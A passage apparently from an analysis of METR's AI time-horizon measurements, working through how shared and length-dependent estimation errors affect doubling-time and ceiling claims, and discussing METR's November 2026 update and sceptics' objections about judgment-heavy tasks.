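| No further growth | 4 months | 9 months |

If the doubling time went from 3.6 to 7.2 months, the horizon would grow about 5.5-fold in the next 18 months instead of 30-fold. Until then, a measurement as imprecise as the one for Opus 4.6 could not distinguish this slowdown from the old trend. Even a complete stop in growth could go unnoticed for 9 months.

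These figures are for one model measured in isolation. Several models tested on the same tasks would reveal a change sooner, because they share many of their errors. On a logarithmic scale, each estimate has three parts:

log(estimated horizon) = log(true horizon) + shared error + the model's own error

Dividing one model's estimated time horizon by another's cancels any error that scales both equally. If every task length is overestimated by a factor of 2.3, models with true horizons of 5 and 10 hours appear to have horizons of 11.5 and 23 hours, and the second is still double the first. This is why the doubling time changed by less than 10% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis.

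A shared error also has a limited effect on dates. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, where Moss argued that 80% horizons were ten times too long, found that such an error would change forecasts by about a year at most. This matches the arithmetic, since a tenfold increase takes 12 months at one doubling every 3.6 months.

Errors that grow with task length don't cancel. One possible example, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test, is that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. Suppose the measured doubling time over a year is 3.6 months. If the tasks at the agents' horizon at the end of the year take twice as long as listed, while the times listed for those at the start are correct, the true doubling time is 2.8 months. If the later tasks take half as long as listed, it is 5.1 months.

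Comparing models on the same tasks also gets harder as the models age. When METR changed its suite in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available, and others would have needed a substantially different scaffold. The new estimates were mostly within the old intervals, but having fewer old models to compare makes it harder to tell whether the pace of progress has changed or only the tasks have.

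A real change can also go undetected when the series of results is short. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in AI progress and found one on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML. It had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, so it had little chance of detecting a change. Its failure to find one was therefore weak evidence that progress on WeirdML had been steady.

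### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's new measurements. The new suite has more open-ended tasks, and some tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the old suite. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons* had predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. There is no sign of a slowdown yet, although one that began in the summer would still be hard to see.

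Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Even if the estimates for the week-long tasks are all four times too high, a task estimated at a 40-hour week takes 10 hours, which is still more than a working day. A ceiling at one day of work is therefore very hard to defend for programming tasks like METR's. A ceiling at 24 hours of work is less clearly wrong, because it could still be right if the estimates were only 1.7 times too high. The results don't settle whether agents can do month-long tasks.

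Errors in the estimates also affect the growth rate, but only if they change with task length. If the longest tasks are overestimated by an extra factor of two, the doubling time over the past year was 5.1 months instead of 3.6. The horizon would still have grown fivefold, which is hard to reconcile with a ceiling near the old limit.

If a working week means a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra is at the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast and well short of the 100 hours she expected in March. The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed and the year isn't over, but it suggests her March revision may have gone too far.

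METR's results were somewhat weaker on costlier tasks. This could be an early sign that agents struggle with bigger projects, but expensive tasks are also the most likely to hit a budget limit before the agent finishes. Rerunning the same tasks with larger budgets would help separate the two explanations.

Models also appear to have worse judgment than people. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Newsroom America reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". That improvement is evidence against a fixed limit. METR has few tasks that test judgment, and its researcher Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

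The gap plausibly comes from how agents are trained. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction. Part of the gap could also come from the scoring, since METR has found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. To separate the two explanations, METR's staff could score designs made by people and by agents without knowing who made each one.

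Sceptics think the gap matters more than the trend. Naam wants forecasters to rely on the much shorter horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google instead of extrapolating from benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration it found may not extend to work that is harder to check. Sayash Kapoor, who defends detailed studies of single runs, told MIT Technology Review he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on those in METR's original suite.

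These objections concern the kind of work, not its length. Even a half-hour task can require judgment, so a gap in judgment doesn't limit agents to tasks below a particular number of hours.
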